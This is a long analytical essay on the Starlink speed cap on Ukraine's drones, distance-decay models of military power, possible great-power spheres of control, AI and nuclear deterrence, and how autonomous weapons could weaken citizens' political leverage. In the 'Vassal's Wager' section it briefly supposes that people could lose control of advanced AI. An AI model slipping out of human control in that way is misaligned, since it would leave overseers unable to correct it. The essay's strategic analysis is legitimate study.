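The motive is also unknown. The day before the cap appeared, Zelensky said Washington had threatened to stop sharing intelligence unless Ukraine stopped attacking Russian refineries. Defence24's *Starlink limit hits Ukraine’s drones. The battlefield depends on SpaceX* calls a political link possible but unproven. A cap on Starshield could punish Ukraine for the refinery attacks but not prevent them, because the service did not work over Russia.

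This confusion makes the cap a poor tool for coercion, because Ukraine cannot know what concession would end it. But the confusion also means that whoever is responsible does not have to defend the decision. An unacknowledged cap may therefore be more useful to a supplier that wants to limit where a client's army can fight than to one that wants the client to sign an agreement.

If Musk did act alone, Washington doesn't fully control the network either. Lidovky.cz's *Trumpova vláda se chtěla zbavit smluv s Muskem. Zjistila, že ho potřebuje* (2025) reports that after he quarrelled with Trump in 2025, American officials reviewed SpaceX's government contracts and concluded that the Pentagon and NASA could not do without most of them. SpaceX had also limited Ukraine's use of Starlink under Biden. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in 2023 that the company had acted to restrict Ukraine from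 using it to control drones, according to Babel's *SpaceX обмежила використання Україною інтернету Starlink для управління дронами*.

### An army of soldiers is harder to switch off

A country that supplies another's army of human soldiers can weaken it by withholding supplies, but this takes time. In July 2025 the Pentagon paused some munitions shipments to Ukraine, including air defence missiles (Holmes, 2025, *US pauses some munitions shipments to Ukraine, including air defense missiles*). Ukrainian crews could keep firing the missiles they had, and Washington resumed deliveries before most troops noticed a difference. South Vietnam's army fought for about two years after American troops left in 1973. Congress cut its aid, commanders rationed fuel and ammunition, and the army collapsed in 1975.

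Soldiers can also improvise by capturing enemy weapons, sending messengers when radios fail and finding other suppliers. A remotely operated drone that loses its link can at best finish a programmed flight or return to base. A patron that cut every link at the start of an enemy attack could disable thousands of such drones before their owner could find a substitute.

Modern soldiers depend on the same networks as remotely operated machines, so the contrast between them is smaller in practice. Ukrainian infantry use Starlink to call for artillery and locate the enemy, and the loss of satellite images in 2025 hurt crewed forces too. But an infantry company that loses its connection can still hold a trench. The more of its soldiers a state replaces with remotely operated machines, the fewer forces it can still use if somebody cuts the links.

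### The middle power as vassal

Some people who model the geopolitics of AI think such dependence could end in complete subordination. They assume fast progress and argue that once AI systems do most AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve it fastest, so its lead will grow until it can overpower everyone else. This might not happen if rivals attacked first or people lost control of the AI. Middle powers are too weak to win the race and mostly unable to stop it, so one might ally with a superpower and hope its ally wins, a strategy known as the "Vassal's Wager".

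A middle power's bet on a patron succeeds only if the patron wins the AI race, keeps control of its AI and avoids a ruinous war with its rivals. If each of these had a probability of one half, given that the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all three would be one in eight. Even if all three happened, the middle power would have given up its autonomy, since it could do nothing if the patron violated its sovereignty.

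Ukraine's experience supports only part of this argument. Someone abroad could stop an important group of its weapons from working properly, and Kyiv could not prevent it. But Ukraine did not behave like a vassal. It kept refusing to withdraw from the land it held, attacked the bridge to occupied Crimea with the help of an Israeli satellite service, and appealed to American lawmakers. The Journal reports that Trump asked Musk to restore service in October after a backlash, including from members of Congress.

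Ukraine could resist because it makes its own drones, has European allies who pay for much of what it needs, and lost only some functions of one network. A middle power that bought its whole robot army from one superpower would have fewer options. The argument for complete subordination also holds only if one superpower is so far ahead that no rival could offer an alternative. If AI progress levels off before then, its proponents think the outcome would be much harder to predict, although they still expect middle powers to lose diplomatic leverage as superpowers automate their economies.

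### Drones that need no link

Better autonomy would make an army less dependent on a foreign supplier's satellite links. If the link is cut, a drone can still navigate by satellite positioning, inertial sensors or its own software, as Defence24 points out, but its operator loses live video and the ability to change the plan. This matters little when the target is fixed, like a refinery, but a great deal when the operator is looking for a fuel truck on a road. Software that reliably recognised fuel trucks would remove much of this disadvantage.

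An army with autonomous weapons would still need chips, batteries and updated software, but withholding them would take weeks or months to do serious harm. A state that replaced remotely operated weapons with autonomous ones could therefore make its army harder for others to disable, provided the state controlled the software. A foreign company that wrote the software could include a rule that stopped the weapons from working in certain places, and the state might not discover the rule until a war.

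### Whether patrons lose clients

A patron that abuses its leverage also gives its clients a reason to leave. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, publicly reminded Musk in October that Europeans were his customers. Andrius Kubilius, the EU defense commissioner, warned that Starlink could lose trust if it breaks contracts that European countries pay for (Vivdych, 2026).

A client's threat to leave is weaker if leaving takes years. Suppose a client's obedience in a crisis is worth 10 to the patron, and the ordinary relationship is worth 3 a year for the next five years. If the client could leave at once, a patron that abused its leverage would gain 10 but lose 15, so it would do better to refrain. If the client needed three years to find a substitute, the patron would lose only the last two years, worth 6, and would come out ahead.

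Ukraine's response fits the slower case. After the first cap, Kyiv sought an extension of its Starshield agreement and negotiated for a much more expensive version without a speed limit. The Ukrainian company Ptashka Drones adapted to the restriction. On 1 December it unveiled another strike drone that relies on the network, with a top speed of 140 km/h, just under the cap.

### What Ukraine and Europe are building instead

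Ukraine's quickest substitutes for SpaceX's service are suited to particular missions. Some drone teams use mobile phone networks, which cover only some areas and are easier to jam. Others use mesh networks, in which drones relay radio signals to one another, but the equipment is expensive and the video often arrives late. HiSKY, the Israeli service used in the attack on the Crimean bridge, works even inside Russia, but it needs specialists at each mission, so Ukraine will probably save it for the most valuable targets. Many drones also have to go back to the factory before they can use anything but SpaceX's service.

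Other satellite networks could do more of Starlink's work, but none is ready to replace it completely. OneWeb, owned by the French company Eutelsat, already works in Ukraine. It has about 650 satellites, compared with more than 11,000 for Starlink, and its terminals cost more. Ukraine is also considering Amazon's network, which would reduce its dependence on Musk but not on the United States.

The European Union expects to give Ukraine access from 2027 to GOVSATCOM, which pools satellite capacity that European governments already have. Kubilius rates it below IRIS², a planned European network of about 290 satellites. The EU does not expect IRIS² to be ready until 2029, at least a year and a half after Ukraine's current Starshield agreement expires.

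## How spheres of control could form and where their borders would run

Great powers have usually found it easier to dominate their neighbours than distant states, because soldiers and ships have to travel and need supplies when they arrive. Most robots have the same limits, although a great power can slow another country's drones from the far side of the world by changing a setting in a satellite network. If machines helped to divide the world into spheres of control, the borders would depend largely on how much strength each power lost over the distance to them.

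### Strength and distance

In 1962 Boulding pictured the world as a line with a rival country at each end. Demarest, Welch and Bartles (2016), in *Risk Distance*, describe how each country's strength declines along the line as its forces move away from home. At some point the two are equally strong, even if one has far more power in total. Boulding drew the decline as a straight line. An exponential curve is easier to calculate with, and serves here only as an illustration:

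power at distance d = P·e^(−kd)

P is a country's strength at home, d is the distance in thousands of kilometres, and k is the loss-of-strength gradient. With every 1,000 km, a country loses about 18 percent of its remaining strength if k is 0.2, or about 10 percent if k is 0.1.

If a great power has a strength of 100 that decays exponentially with distance, at a rate k of 0.2 per 1,000 km, it can bring 20 to bear at 8,000 km. If k is 0.1, it can bring 45. A local state at that distance with a strength of 30 keeps its independence in the first case but loses it in the second. Halving k also doubles the distance at which the great power can match such a state, from about 6,000 to 12,000 km. A circle with a radius of 6,000 km covers about a fifth of the Earth's surface, and one with a radius of 12,000 km covers about two thirds.

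Now suppose two rivals, A and B, are a distance D apart and have strengths PA and PB. They are equally strong at this distance from A:

D/2 + ln(PA/PB)/(2k)

If the rivals are equally strong, the border lies midway between them whatever the value of k. If A is stronger, the border lies on B's side of the midpoint, and a smaller k moves it closer to B. The table shows the results when A has a strength of 150, B has 100, they are 10,000 km apart, and each state between them has a strength of 30.

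| k | Border's distance from A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | no common border | A dominates states up to 4,000 km away and B up to 3,000 km, with independent states between |
| 0.2 | 6,000 km | Two spheres that meet |
| 0.1 | 7,000 km | Two spheres that meet, with A's reaching more than twice as far |
| 0.03 | no border | A is stronger than B even in B's homeland |

In this example, the two spheres meet only if k is between about 0.04 and 0.28. If force became easier to transport, k would fall, which would at first help the great powers divide up the states between them. If k kept falling, the stronger of the two powers would have the advantage everywhere. The scenario therefore requires that distance no longer protects small states but still protects the great powers from each other.

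Boulding concluded from his diagram that stationing American forces in Europe made more sense than adding to the total American arsenal. In the exponential version, basing forces 5,000 km closer to a rival has the same effect there as multiplying total strength by 2.7 if k is 0.2, or by 1.6 if k is 0.1.

Spheres would probably meet at straits, mountain ranges and the borders of existing states, even where the balance of strength alone would put the line a few hundred kilometres away. Demarest and colleagues point out that mountains help people escape a pursuer, and that an existing frontier can stop a squad whose leaders fear the consequences of crossing it. The Taliban used Pakistan as a sanctuary in this way.

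### Whether robots lose less strength on the way

Markowitz and Fariss (2013), in *Going the Distance*, studied international military disputes from 1870 to 2000 and found that states sent forces abroad more often, and farther, as the cost of doing so fell or their wealth grew. If robots made distant operations much cheaper, great powers would probably undertake more of them.

Robots would save some of the cost of supplying people. Demarest and colleagues repeat an office estimate, which they could not trace to a written source, that lunch for one American soldier in Afghanistan's Arghandab district cost about $130. They also repeat a rumour that $20 of that could end up with the Taliban as payments along the supply route. Robots would still need fuel or charged batteries, spare parts and mechanics, and the mechanics would need to be fed.

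Automation saves less transport for heavy forces. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, ships carried about 85 percent of the dry cargo that the United States sent to the region. A tank with software in place of its crew would weigh nearly as much, and its shells and fuel would still need to be shipped. Automation saves more transport for light surveillance drones, some of which can fly to a distant region by themselves.

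American experience suggests that a power that uses drones still needs bases, but of a different kind. Shaw (2017), in *Robot Wars*, describes a shift from large bases that house soldiers to small ones that are often little more than runways for drones, such as Chabelley Airfield in Djibouti. Larger hubs support the small bases, and stations in Britain and Australia supply satellite information. Shaw lists 23 other countries that had been integral to American drone operations. He expects such a network to make distance matter less, and imagines an American empire enforced by robots.

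The network also depended on governments that could change their minds or lose power. Shaw's examples of a hub and a small base were in Afghanistan and Niger. The United States lost its Afghan bases when it left in 2021, and Niger's military rulers made American forces leave in 2024. Drones accounted for 56 percent of the weapons that the US Air Force released in Afghanistan in 2015, up from 5 percent in 2011, but they did not keep the Afghan government in power. A great power whose robots could guard their own runways might ignore an order to leave, but it would then be occupying part of the country.

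Defenders can also make the last part of the journey much more dangerous. Boulding himself later thought that forward bases were losing importance, because transport was faster and safer and weapons could fly further. Beaumont (2018), in *The furthest the weakest how logistics creates national power*, argues that the trend reversed as other countries acquired weapons that could keep an enemy's forces out of a region. Ukraine has since used missiles and robot boats to drive Russia's fleet from the western Black Sea. From late 2023, Yemen's Houthi movement, with far less money than any great power, used drones and missiles to make shipping companies send many of their vessels around Africa.

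Using a single value of k for the whole journey hides this effect. Suppose robots and cheap transport reduce k to 0.1 for the first 7,000 km of an 8,000 km journey, but the defender's drones raise it to 0.8 for the last 1,000 km. A great power with a strength of 100 then arrives with 22, about as much as if k had stayed at 0.2 throughout, so the state with a strength of 30 keeps its independence.

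In *The U.S. Military's Real Foe*, published in 19FortyFive, Patrick Hulme and Gartzke argue that distance reduces a state's interest in a conflict and its information about it, as well as its ability to supply its forces. They attribute the American defeat in Vietnam to weaker resolve, since the United States could get its forces there but had trouble persuading its public that the war mattered. Robots might make lack of interest less of a handicap by sparing soldiers. Better surveillance would do little to reveal an enemy's intentions. Americans misjudged China's intentions in 1950 when they advanced through North Korea, and China entered the war.

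Taiwan, about 1,700 km from Beijing and 12,600 km from Washington, illustrates how much the gradient could matter. If strength were measured by annual military spending, China would have 336 at home and the United States 954. At Taiwan, China would be about three times as strong as the United States with k at 0.2, but the two would be almost equal with k at 0.1. The calculation leaves out American bases in Japan and the Chinese weapons that threaten them, but it shows that a lower gradient would help the United States there more than China. Easier power projection could therefore weaken a Chinese sphere in East Asia.

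Robots will probably reduce the loss of military strength over distance most for surveillance and light strikes against poorly defended states, and least for large forces that have to cross water within range of a well-armed defender. If so, great powers would reach further into the Sahel or Central Asia, but not necessarily into Taiwan or Poland.

### Nuclear weapons and the states in between

The formula does not account for nuclear deterrence, so it gives an absurd result for China and Russia. Beijing and Moscow are about 5,800 km apart, and China spends almost twice as much as Russia on its military. With k at 0.2, the point of equal strength lies about 4,300 km from Beijing, near the Ural Mountains, so most of Siberia would be on China's side. But Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads, and China could not take Siberia without risking the destruction of its own cities.

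A great power that wants to expand therefore has good reason to look for states that have no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed protector. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union avoided open battle with each other but fought, or armed others to fight, in Korea, Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan. Robots could make such wars easier to wage. A great power could send a client thousands of machines without sending pilots whom the enemy might capture, and its rival could do the same for the other side.

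Nuclear weapons also limit how completely the United States, Russia and China could divide the world. Six other states have nuclear weapons: Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The three powers could dominate much of the world while leaving these states independent, but India, with more than 1.4 billion people, would be a serious obstacle to any sphere in South Asia.

Some analysts fear that AI could weaken this protection. Software could search satellite images for mobile missile launchers, sensor networks could track submarines, and interceptors could become more accurate. An attacker might then hope to destroy most of an enemy's arsenal before launch and intercept the few missiles that remained.

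To avoid retaliation, the attacker would have to destroy or intercept almost every warhead. If the target has 300 warheads, and the attacker destroys 95 percent of them before launch and stops 80 percent of the rest, an average of three get through, and the chance that none does is about 5 percent. If the attacker could destroy 99 percent and stop 90 percent of the rest, the chance that none gets through would be 74 percent. Few leaders would accept the remaining one in four chance of losing at least one city for the sake of a larger sphere.

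These figures assume that each warhead's fate is independent of the others, but a single undetected submarine could carry dozens of warheads. The attacker also could not rehearse against the real target, and the target could respond by adding missiles, using decoys and moving its launchers more often. Sixty years of missile defence work have not produced a system that can reliably stop a large attack, mainly because decoys and extra warheads cost less than interceptors.

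Small arsenals would become vulnerable first. Against 50 warheads, the more capable attacker in the example would have a 95 percent chance of escaping retaliation entirely. AI might therefore remove the deterrent of a state like North Korea long before it threatened Russia's. That would make it easier for the great powers to divide the world among themselves, while the loss of Russian or Chinese deterrence would favour one dominant power. A government that believed its arsenal was becoming vulnerable, even mistakenly, might launch its missiles early for fear of losing them.

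### The partition of Africa

European states controlled roughly a tenth of Africa in 1870. By 1914 they controlled almost all of it, with Ethiopia and Liberia the exceptions. Steamships and railways helped armies keep more of their strength far from home, quinine protected soldiers from malaria, and machine guns gave small forces an enormous advantage. At Omdurman in 1898, a British-led army killed more than 10,000 Sudanese and lost about 50 of its own men. The rival empires settled most of their borders by treaty. When British and French forces met at Fashoda on the upper Nile, also in 1898, France withdrew rather than fight.

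The European partition of Africa is the closest precedent for a few powers using better weapons to divide a continent. Where the gap in weapons closed, conquest could fail. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and artillery, and its army defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. European governments were aware of this danger and had already agreed, in the Brussels Act of 1890, to restrict sales of modern firearms across much of Africa.

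A similar embargo would be harder to enforce now, because companies sell cameras, motors and chips for drones all over the world. The colonial powers also recruited most of their soldiers and police locally. They won battles with machine guns but needed these recruits to hold the territory afterwards, and their empires became much harder to keep once local people demanded independence. Autonomous machines might one day reduce this dependence on local recruits.

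The comparison also fails because, when Africa's partition began, most of its people did not live in states that outsiders recognised. Today a conqueror would face an existing government, probably with embassies, allies and a seat at the United Nations. Such recognition does not prevent an attack, but it makes it easier for a government in exile to find money and weapons.

### The Cold War blocs

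The blocs in Europe formed where armies stopped in 1945. At Yalta that February, Stalin signed a declaration that promised free elections in liberated countries, but Soviet troops were in Poland and the Western allies had no practical way to enforce the promise. The border between the blocs stayed almost unchanged for more than 40 years, partly because both sides had nuclear weapons and feared that an attempt to move it would start a third world war.

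The Cold War blocs in Europe show how an agreed or accepted border can outlast a rivalry, but they are a poor model of how machines could create one. Millions of soldiers fought their way to the dividing line, and the Soviet Union then kept hundreds of thousands in Eastern Europe to preserve its control. A power with robots might need far fewer people, but it would first have to get the machines there against resistance from states that were not already exhausted by a world war.

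Much of the world also stayed outside the blocs or moved between them. Yugoslavia broke with Moscow in 1948, and China followed after 1960. Twenty-five governments attended the first summit of the Non-Aligned Movement in Belgrade in 1961. Many of them took aid from both sides, and a country that could credibly threaten to change patrons had some power over its current one. With three great powers instead of two, weak states might have even more chances to bargain.

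### Orwell's rule about costly weapons

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, Orwell first asked how difficult the new bomb was to make. He proposed as a general rule that despotism tends to prevail when the dominant weapon is expensive, while a cheap and simple weapon gives ordinary people a chance. Tanks, battleships and bombers strengthen states that already have large industries. Muskets and rifles, which many countries could make or smuggle, helped the American and French revolutions and let the Boers and Abyssinians fight for their independence.

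Orwell expected the atomic bomb to leave two or three superstates in charge of the world, because building it took an enormous industrial effort. They would tacitly agree not to use the bomb on each other and would threaten only people who could not retaliate. He thought three empires were already forming, around the United States, the Soviet Union and, less certainly, China. No empire would be able to conquer the others, and the subjects of all three would lose the power to revolt.

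Orwell was right that the superpowers would spare each other, but largely wrong about the rest. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now. Nuclear-armed states lost wars in Algeria, Vietnam and Afghanistan, because an atomic bomb was of little use for governing a village or finding a guerrilla in it. Cheap rifles mattered more there. Orwell's rule works better if it refers to the weapon that determines who controls the ground, which may not be the most destructive one.

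By Orwell's rule, autonomous weapons could help either the weak or the strong. Orwell wrote that an atomic bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended national sovereignty and the police state, and many small drones do cost about as much as a bicycle. But a drone army also needs magnets, batteries, software and perhaps satellites, which come from a few countries. Orwell also wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak only as long as there is no answer to it. If great powers found a cheap way to stop small drones, expensive weapons would again matter most.

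A laboratory experiment gives his rule some support. *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* extends Boulding's model to include fixed costs, which a participant has to pay before it can fight. When the researchers raised these costs, participants were more likely to end up with exclusive territories. A satellite network is one such cost. If every state and militia could join a conflict with a few thousand drones, their zones would probably overlap and be contested. An experiment on individuals is weak evidence about governments, but the result is a reason to doubt that cheap weapons would produce tidy borders.

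### Four routes into a sphere

Conquest is the most obvious way to extend a sphere, but probably the least common in a world of well-armed states. Autonomous weapons would make it most attractive in territory with valuable resources and few people, since a hostile city would still be hard to occupy. The border would run wherever the attacker's advance stopped, so it might be irregular. Both sides would have to guard it.

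A weak state may instead ask for protection. In 1899 the ruler of Kuwait, who feared the Ottoman Empire, promised Britain that he would not give up territory or receive foreign representatives without its consent. Britain promised him its support. Since 2018 the president of the Central African Republic has relied on Russian mercenaries against rebels. Robots could make protection easier to offer, because a patron could guard a client's capital without risking many of its own people.

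A client state protected by a patron's autonomous weapons would be in danger once it wanted the patron to leave. Foreign soldiers may hesitate to fire on the people they came to protect, but autonomous weapons would follow whatever rules their owner had given them. The patron could therefore turn protection into control without an invasion. The borders of such a sphere would depend on whom local rulers feared, so a state might join a distant patron to escape a powerful neighbour.

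A sphere can also grow when one country depends on another's technology, as Ukraine's trouble with Starshield showed on a small scale. Companies could be as important as governments here. Segal warns that AI firms could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. A great power that controlled those firms could use the same threat to dictate a client state's foreign policy.

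Dependence follows contracts and technical standards more than distance. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42, which had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The United Arab Emirates is much closer to China than to the United States. Software can therefore create spheres made up of countries that don't border each other. One country may also buy its drones from China and its satellite service from the United States. Both suppliers could then put pressure on it, but it would have some ability to use the competition between them to bargain.

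Great powers can also divide territory by agreement. In October 1944 Churchill offered Stalin 90 percent of the influence in Romania in return for 90 percent for Britain in Greece. Stalin largely kept out of Greece afterwards, and Britain could do little about Romania. The Nazi–Soviet pact of 1939 divided Eastern Europe, but Germany broke it after 22 months. These agreements worked best when they matched what each side could already enforce. They could save great powers a fight over a border, but a strong local state could still refuse to obey.

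These routes would probably combine. A small state might buy a great power's drones, ask for more help when its neighbour became threatening, and later find that the great powers had agreed which of them would have final authority over it. Spheres of control seem most likely to begin with dependence and protection, because these let a great power extend its control without first defeating an army or governing a hostile population.

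### The politics of spheres in 2025 and 2026

American policy has moved openly towards a sphere in the Western Hemisphere. In its National Security Strategy of late 2025, the Trump administration said that the United States would "assert and enforce" a Trump version of the Monroe Doctrine (Cook, 2026, *How Trump, Xi and Putin want to divide up the world map*). President Monroe warned European powers in 1823 to stay out of Latin America, and in 1904 Theodore Roosevelt extended the doctrine to justify American intervention in countries that could not manage their own affairs. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that relied on helicopters and elite soldiers.

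Russia's war in Ukraine and China's claim to Taiwan both fit a pattern of great powers trying to control places near their borders. Defense Priorities' *Grand strategy The balance of power* describes the United States as strongest in the Western Hemisphere, China in East Asia and Russia in Eastern Europe. No great power is located in the Middle East, where several regional powers compete. A three-way division would therefore be easiest to imagine in the Americas and hardest in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia.

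On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China, for their first three-way summit. Many commentators called it a second Yalta. According to Eurasia Review's *A New Yalta?*, the summit produced only a symbolic declaration on nuclear risks, energy supply and reform of the United Nations, with no breakthrough on Ukraine, Iran or Taiwan. Washington wanted deals, Beijing wanted a central place in world affairs, and Moscow wanted recognition as an equal.

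The United States, China and Russia do not act as if they had settled on a division of the world, though a secret understanding is possible. The United States attacked Iran in 2026, far from its own hemisphere. A Chinese state company runs a large new port at Chancay in Peru, and Russian forces are still active in Africa. If the three powers accepted one another's spheres, they would probably pull back from at least some of these places.

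Unlike today's leaders, the allies of 1945 also had the advantage of having just defeated a common enemy, and their troops already occupied much of the territory they were discussing. Westcott (2026) argues in *Pourquoi Trump, Xi et Poutine ne peuvent pas se partager le monde* that a new partition is an illusion because of state sovereignty, economic interdependence, popular resistance and new military technology. The scenario assumes that military technology has the opposite effect, but Ukraine's defence so far supports Westcott's view more than the scenario's.

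None of these policies needed autonomous weapons. Russia sent soldiers into Ukraine, and the American government used tariffs and threats as well as force. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that leaders of great powers want spheres of control and will take risks for them. If autonomous weapons make control cheaper, some governments will be ready to take advantage.

### What would produce a different world

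To dominate the world, a single power would need a lead large enough to overcome the effect of distance. In the exponential model, a state 10,000 km from its rival would have to be 7.4 times as strong to match it on the rival's home territory if k were 0.2, but only 2.7 times as strong if k were 0.1. Very fast growth in robot output could create such a lead. Before its rivals combined against it, the leader would also have to overcome their nuclear weapons or persuade them to disarm.

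A lead does not guarantee that a state will use it to dominate. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only nuclear power and had by far the largest economy, yet it did not prevent the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Rivals can also decide to catch up. Markowitz and Fariss (2018) argue in *Power, proximity, and democracy* that states build forces for distant operations when they face a competitive environment. They say this helps explain why the world had one leading military power for a quarter of a century despite having several large economies, and why rising powers may now change that.

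If machines helped defenders more than attackers, the likelier result would be many well-defended small states. According to the economist McGuire, each state must ensure that capturing it would take more resources than any aggressor can muster, or more than the territory is worth. Whether every state can do this at once depends partly on how effective attack is relative to defence.

In the earlier example, with k at 0.2, A could dominate states with a strength of 30 up to 8,000 km away, and B could do so up to 6,000 km. If machines let defenders hold off forces three times as strong as their own, those distances would fall to about 2,600 and 500 km. Most of the states between A and B would then stay independent, though they would still need stockpiles of machines, and software that no patron could disable. Neighbours could also combine their forces if they trusted one another to send help.

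Little would change if robots turned out to be expensive to use far from home and remained dependent on people. Demarest and colleagues judged in 2016 that sending an American armoured brigade uninvited to most of the world's land would be imprudent. Mazarr (2020) listed long-distance power projection among the military tasks that the United States might have to give up or do more cheaply. Hulme and Gartzke expect distance to keep favouring existing borders, since only the attacker has to overcome it. They think even the narrow Taiwan Strait gives Taiwan considerable protection.

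## How long such a division could last, and what it would mean for the people inside

Autonomous weapons might remove only some of the pressures that ended Portugal's African empire. By 1974 Portugal had been fighting independence movements in Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique for up to 13 years, and was spending about 40 percent of its budget on the military. Officers who saw no way to win overthrew the government that April, and all the African colonies were independent by the end of 1975. An army of machines would have had few officers to rebel, but Portugal would still have had to pay for the wars, and the guerrillas would still have had bases in neighbouring countries.

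### What ended earlier empires and blocs

Revolts have often ended empires by making them too great a burden to keep, even where the imperial army was winning. France kept more than 400,000 troops in Algeria and had broken up most of the rebels' large units by 1960, but it left in 1962 because the French public was tired of the war. Autonomous weapons would spare soldiers in such a war, but revolts would remain a danger in populous places, where an occupier would still need many police, informants and officials.

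Soldiers who refuse orders can bring down a ruler within days. In March 1917 Tsar Nicholas II ordered troops in Petrograd, then Russia's capital, to suppress demonstrations. Some units fired on the crowds, but most of the garrison soon joined the protesters, and the Tsar abdicated. Autonomous weapons could remove this danger almost completely, but a ruler who has them can still decide that repression is wrong or not worth it. They would not have saved the Soviet bloc in 1989, because Mikhail Gorbachev chose not to use the more than 300,000 soldiers the Soviet Union had in East Germany.

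Empires have also run out of money. In 1947 Britain's public debt was about two and a half times its yearly output. That year Britain told the United States that it could no longer support Greece and Turkey, and it left India. Cheaper forces would ease this kind of strain only if rivals did not spend the same savings on more weapons. The Soviet Union spent perhaps 15 percent of its output on its military because it was trying to match a richer opponent, which would still have been richer if both sides had used robots.

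Unequal growth is the cause of collapse that automation is least likely to remove. Germany overtook Britain in steel production in the 1890s and made more than twice as much by 1913. If robots can build more robots, one power could outgrow another much faster than that. Autonomous weapons would therefore protect a ruler far better against his own soldiers than against a faster-growing rival.

### Military service and political rights

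Rulers who need soldiers also have a reason to treat them well in peacetime. In the 1950s, the sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued that societies become more equal as the state uses a larger share of the population for military purposes, because a ruler who needs many soldiers has to reward them and cannot easily suppress them. He called this share the military participation ratio. Counting only people on active duty, the ratio in the United States fell from almost 9 percent in 1945 to about 0.4 percent today, and machines could bring it close to zero.

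Andreski also doubted that a liberal state like the United States would keep its traditions after establishing world hegemony, according to History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski*. The same doubt applies to a democracy that rules a large sphere of control, because it would have fewer enemies that it needed its citizens' help to fight.

Taxes provide some of the best evidence for the theory. *The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2010) argues that mass mobilisation led to demands for heavier taxes on the rich, because it seemed fair that they should give their money when the state was conscripting poor men to fight. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918, and reached 94 percent in 1944. A study by Juliana Londoño Vélez, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), also found that top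 rates rose substantially during wars in which more than 2 percent of the population served.

Democracy alone seems to have had much less effect. According to EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's later book, the two found little evidence that countries taxed the rich heavily because they had become democratic. In the Freeman Spogli Institute interview *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, Scheve said that future wars are more likely to involve drones and professional soldiers than mass armies, so he does not expect a return to the high top tax rates of the post-war years.

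Military service has also helped men win the vote, but mainly in wartime. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) studied countries where some men still could not vote, from the early nineteenth century onwards. Its data contain 47 extensions of the vote to poorer men in 1,371 country-years. The table gives its estimates of the chance of an extension in one year, and over four years if the yearly chance stayed the same.

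| Situation | Chance in one year | Chance over four years |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription, in peace or war | 1.5% | 6% |
| Conscription in peacetime | 2.3% | 9% |
| Conscription in wartime | 11.9% | 40% |

The difference between the first two rows is too small to be statistically reliable, so conscripts seem to have gained political power only when they risked their lives. Ingesson and colleagues also found that conscription did not make governments more likely to give women the vote. This supports the idea of a bargain, since states almost never conscripted women.

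The same study found that conscription had no effect on other democratic reforms and did not protect democracies from coups. Chile's army used conscripts in its 1973 coup. French conscripts in Algeria helped defeat a revolt by their generals in 1961, but this was unusual. Conscripts find it hard to organise a refusal, and professional officers still command them.

### Democracies without mass armies

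Democracy has survived in countries with small professional armies, which suggests that rulers did not share power only because they needed many soldiers. Asal, Conrad and Toronto (2016) found that democracies are less likely than other states to use conscription. Many European democracies abolished it after 1989, and their citizens kept the vote. *The Future of Conscription* describes the abolition as the last step in a long decline of the military's role in these societies. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has remained a democracy since.

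Conscription is also compatible with extreme repression. North Korea has more than a million soldiers in a population of about 26 million, a ratio of at least 4 percent, and its people have no political rights. Eritrea conscripts men and women, often for many years, and has never held a national election. Andreski did not think the participation ratio explained everything, and a state can evidently keep a large army without giving its soldiers much if it watches them closely.

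The timing also fits the theory poorly. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on robot soldiers, argues that gunpowder helped democracy by making large numbers of ordinary men more useful than armoured horsemen. A reader replied that archers, pikemen and guns had clearly ended the horsemen's dominance by about 1500. Europe's first large democracies came some three centuries later.

Some soldiers also receive much less for their service than others. The sociologist Yagil Levy calls a group's ability to turn military service into rights "convertibility", and it depends on more than the participation ratio. In French West Africa, for example, France confirmed the citizenship of people from four towns in Senegal in 1916. Their deputy in Paris had linked citizenship to military service. France also conscripted men from the rest of the region, but most of them remained subjects without a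 vote.

Military service looks like one way people gained rights, but not a requirement for keeping them. But the democracies that gave up conscription still needed people as taxpayers, workers and professional soldiers, so they do not show what happens when a state does not need people for any of these roles. People in the outer parts of a sphere would be in a worse position than citizens at its centre, because many would have no vote in the country that controlled them and no service to offer in exchange for one.

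### States that need neither soldiers nor taxpayers

Kulveit and colleagues expect states to neglect people they no longer need. They argue that states now need people for policing and the daily work of government, as well as for taxes and military service. A government has to avoid antagonising its police and army too much, or the population from which they come. Officials and judges can also soften a bad law when they apply it. If AI did all this work, elections might continue, but voters would have little power to back up their votes. Surveillance could also let the state stop a protest before it grew large enough to matter.

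Their main comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use, repeats the comparison but says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state provides citizens with free health care and many government jobs. The Gulf monarchies suggest a different future, in which people live comfortably but have little say in government. In 2024 Kuwait's emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

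Norway shows that oil wealth doesn't have to end democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has put much of the money into a public fund. People who already have the vote could similarly claim a share of the income from machines before they lose their bargaining power. But Norway still needs its workers and still conscripts soldiers, so it is a weaker test than a fully automated state would be. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho regards the collapse of democratic institutions under advanced AI as a "tail risk", an unlikely but very damaging outcome, and says that AI might instead create abundance and unprecedented freedom.

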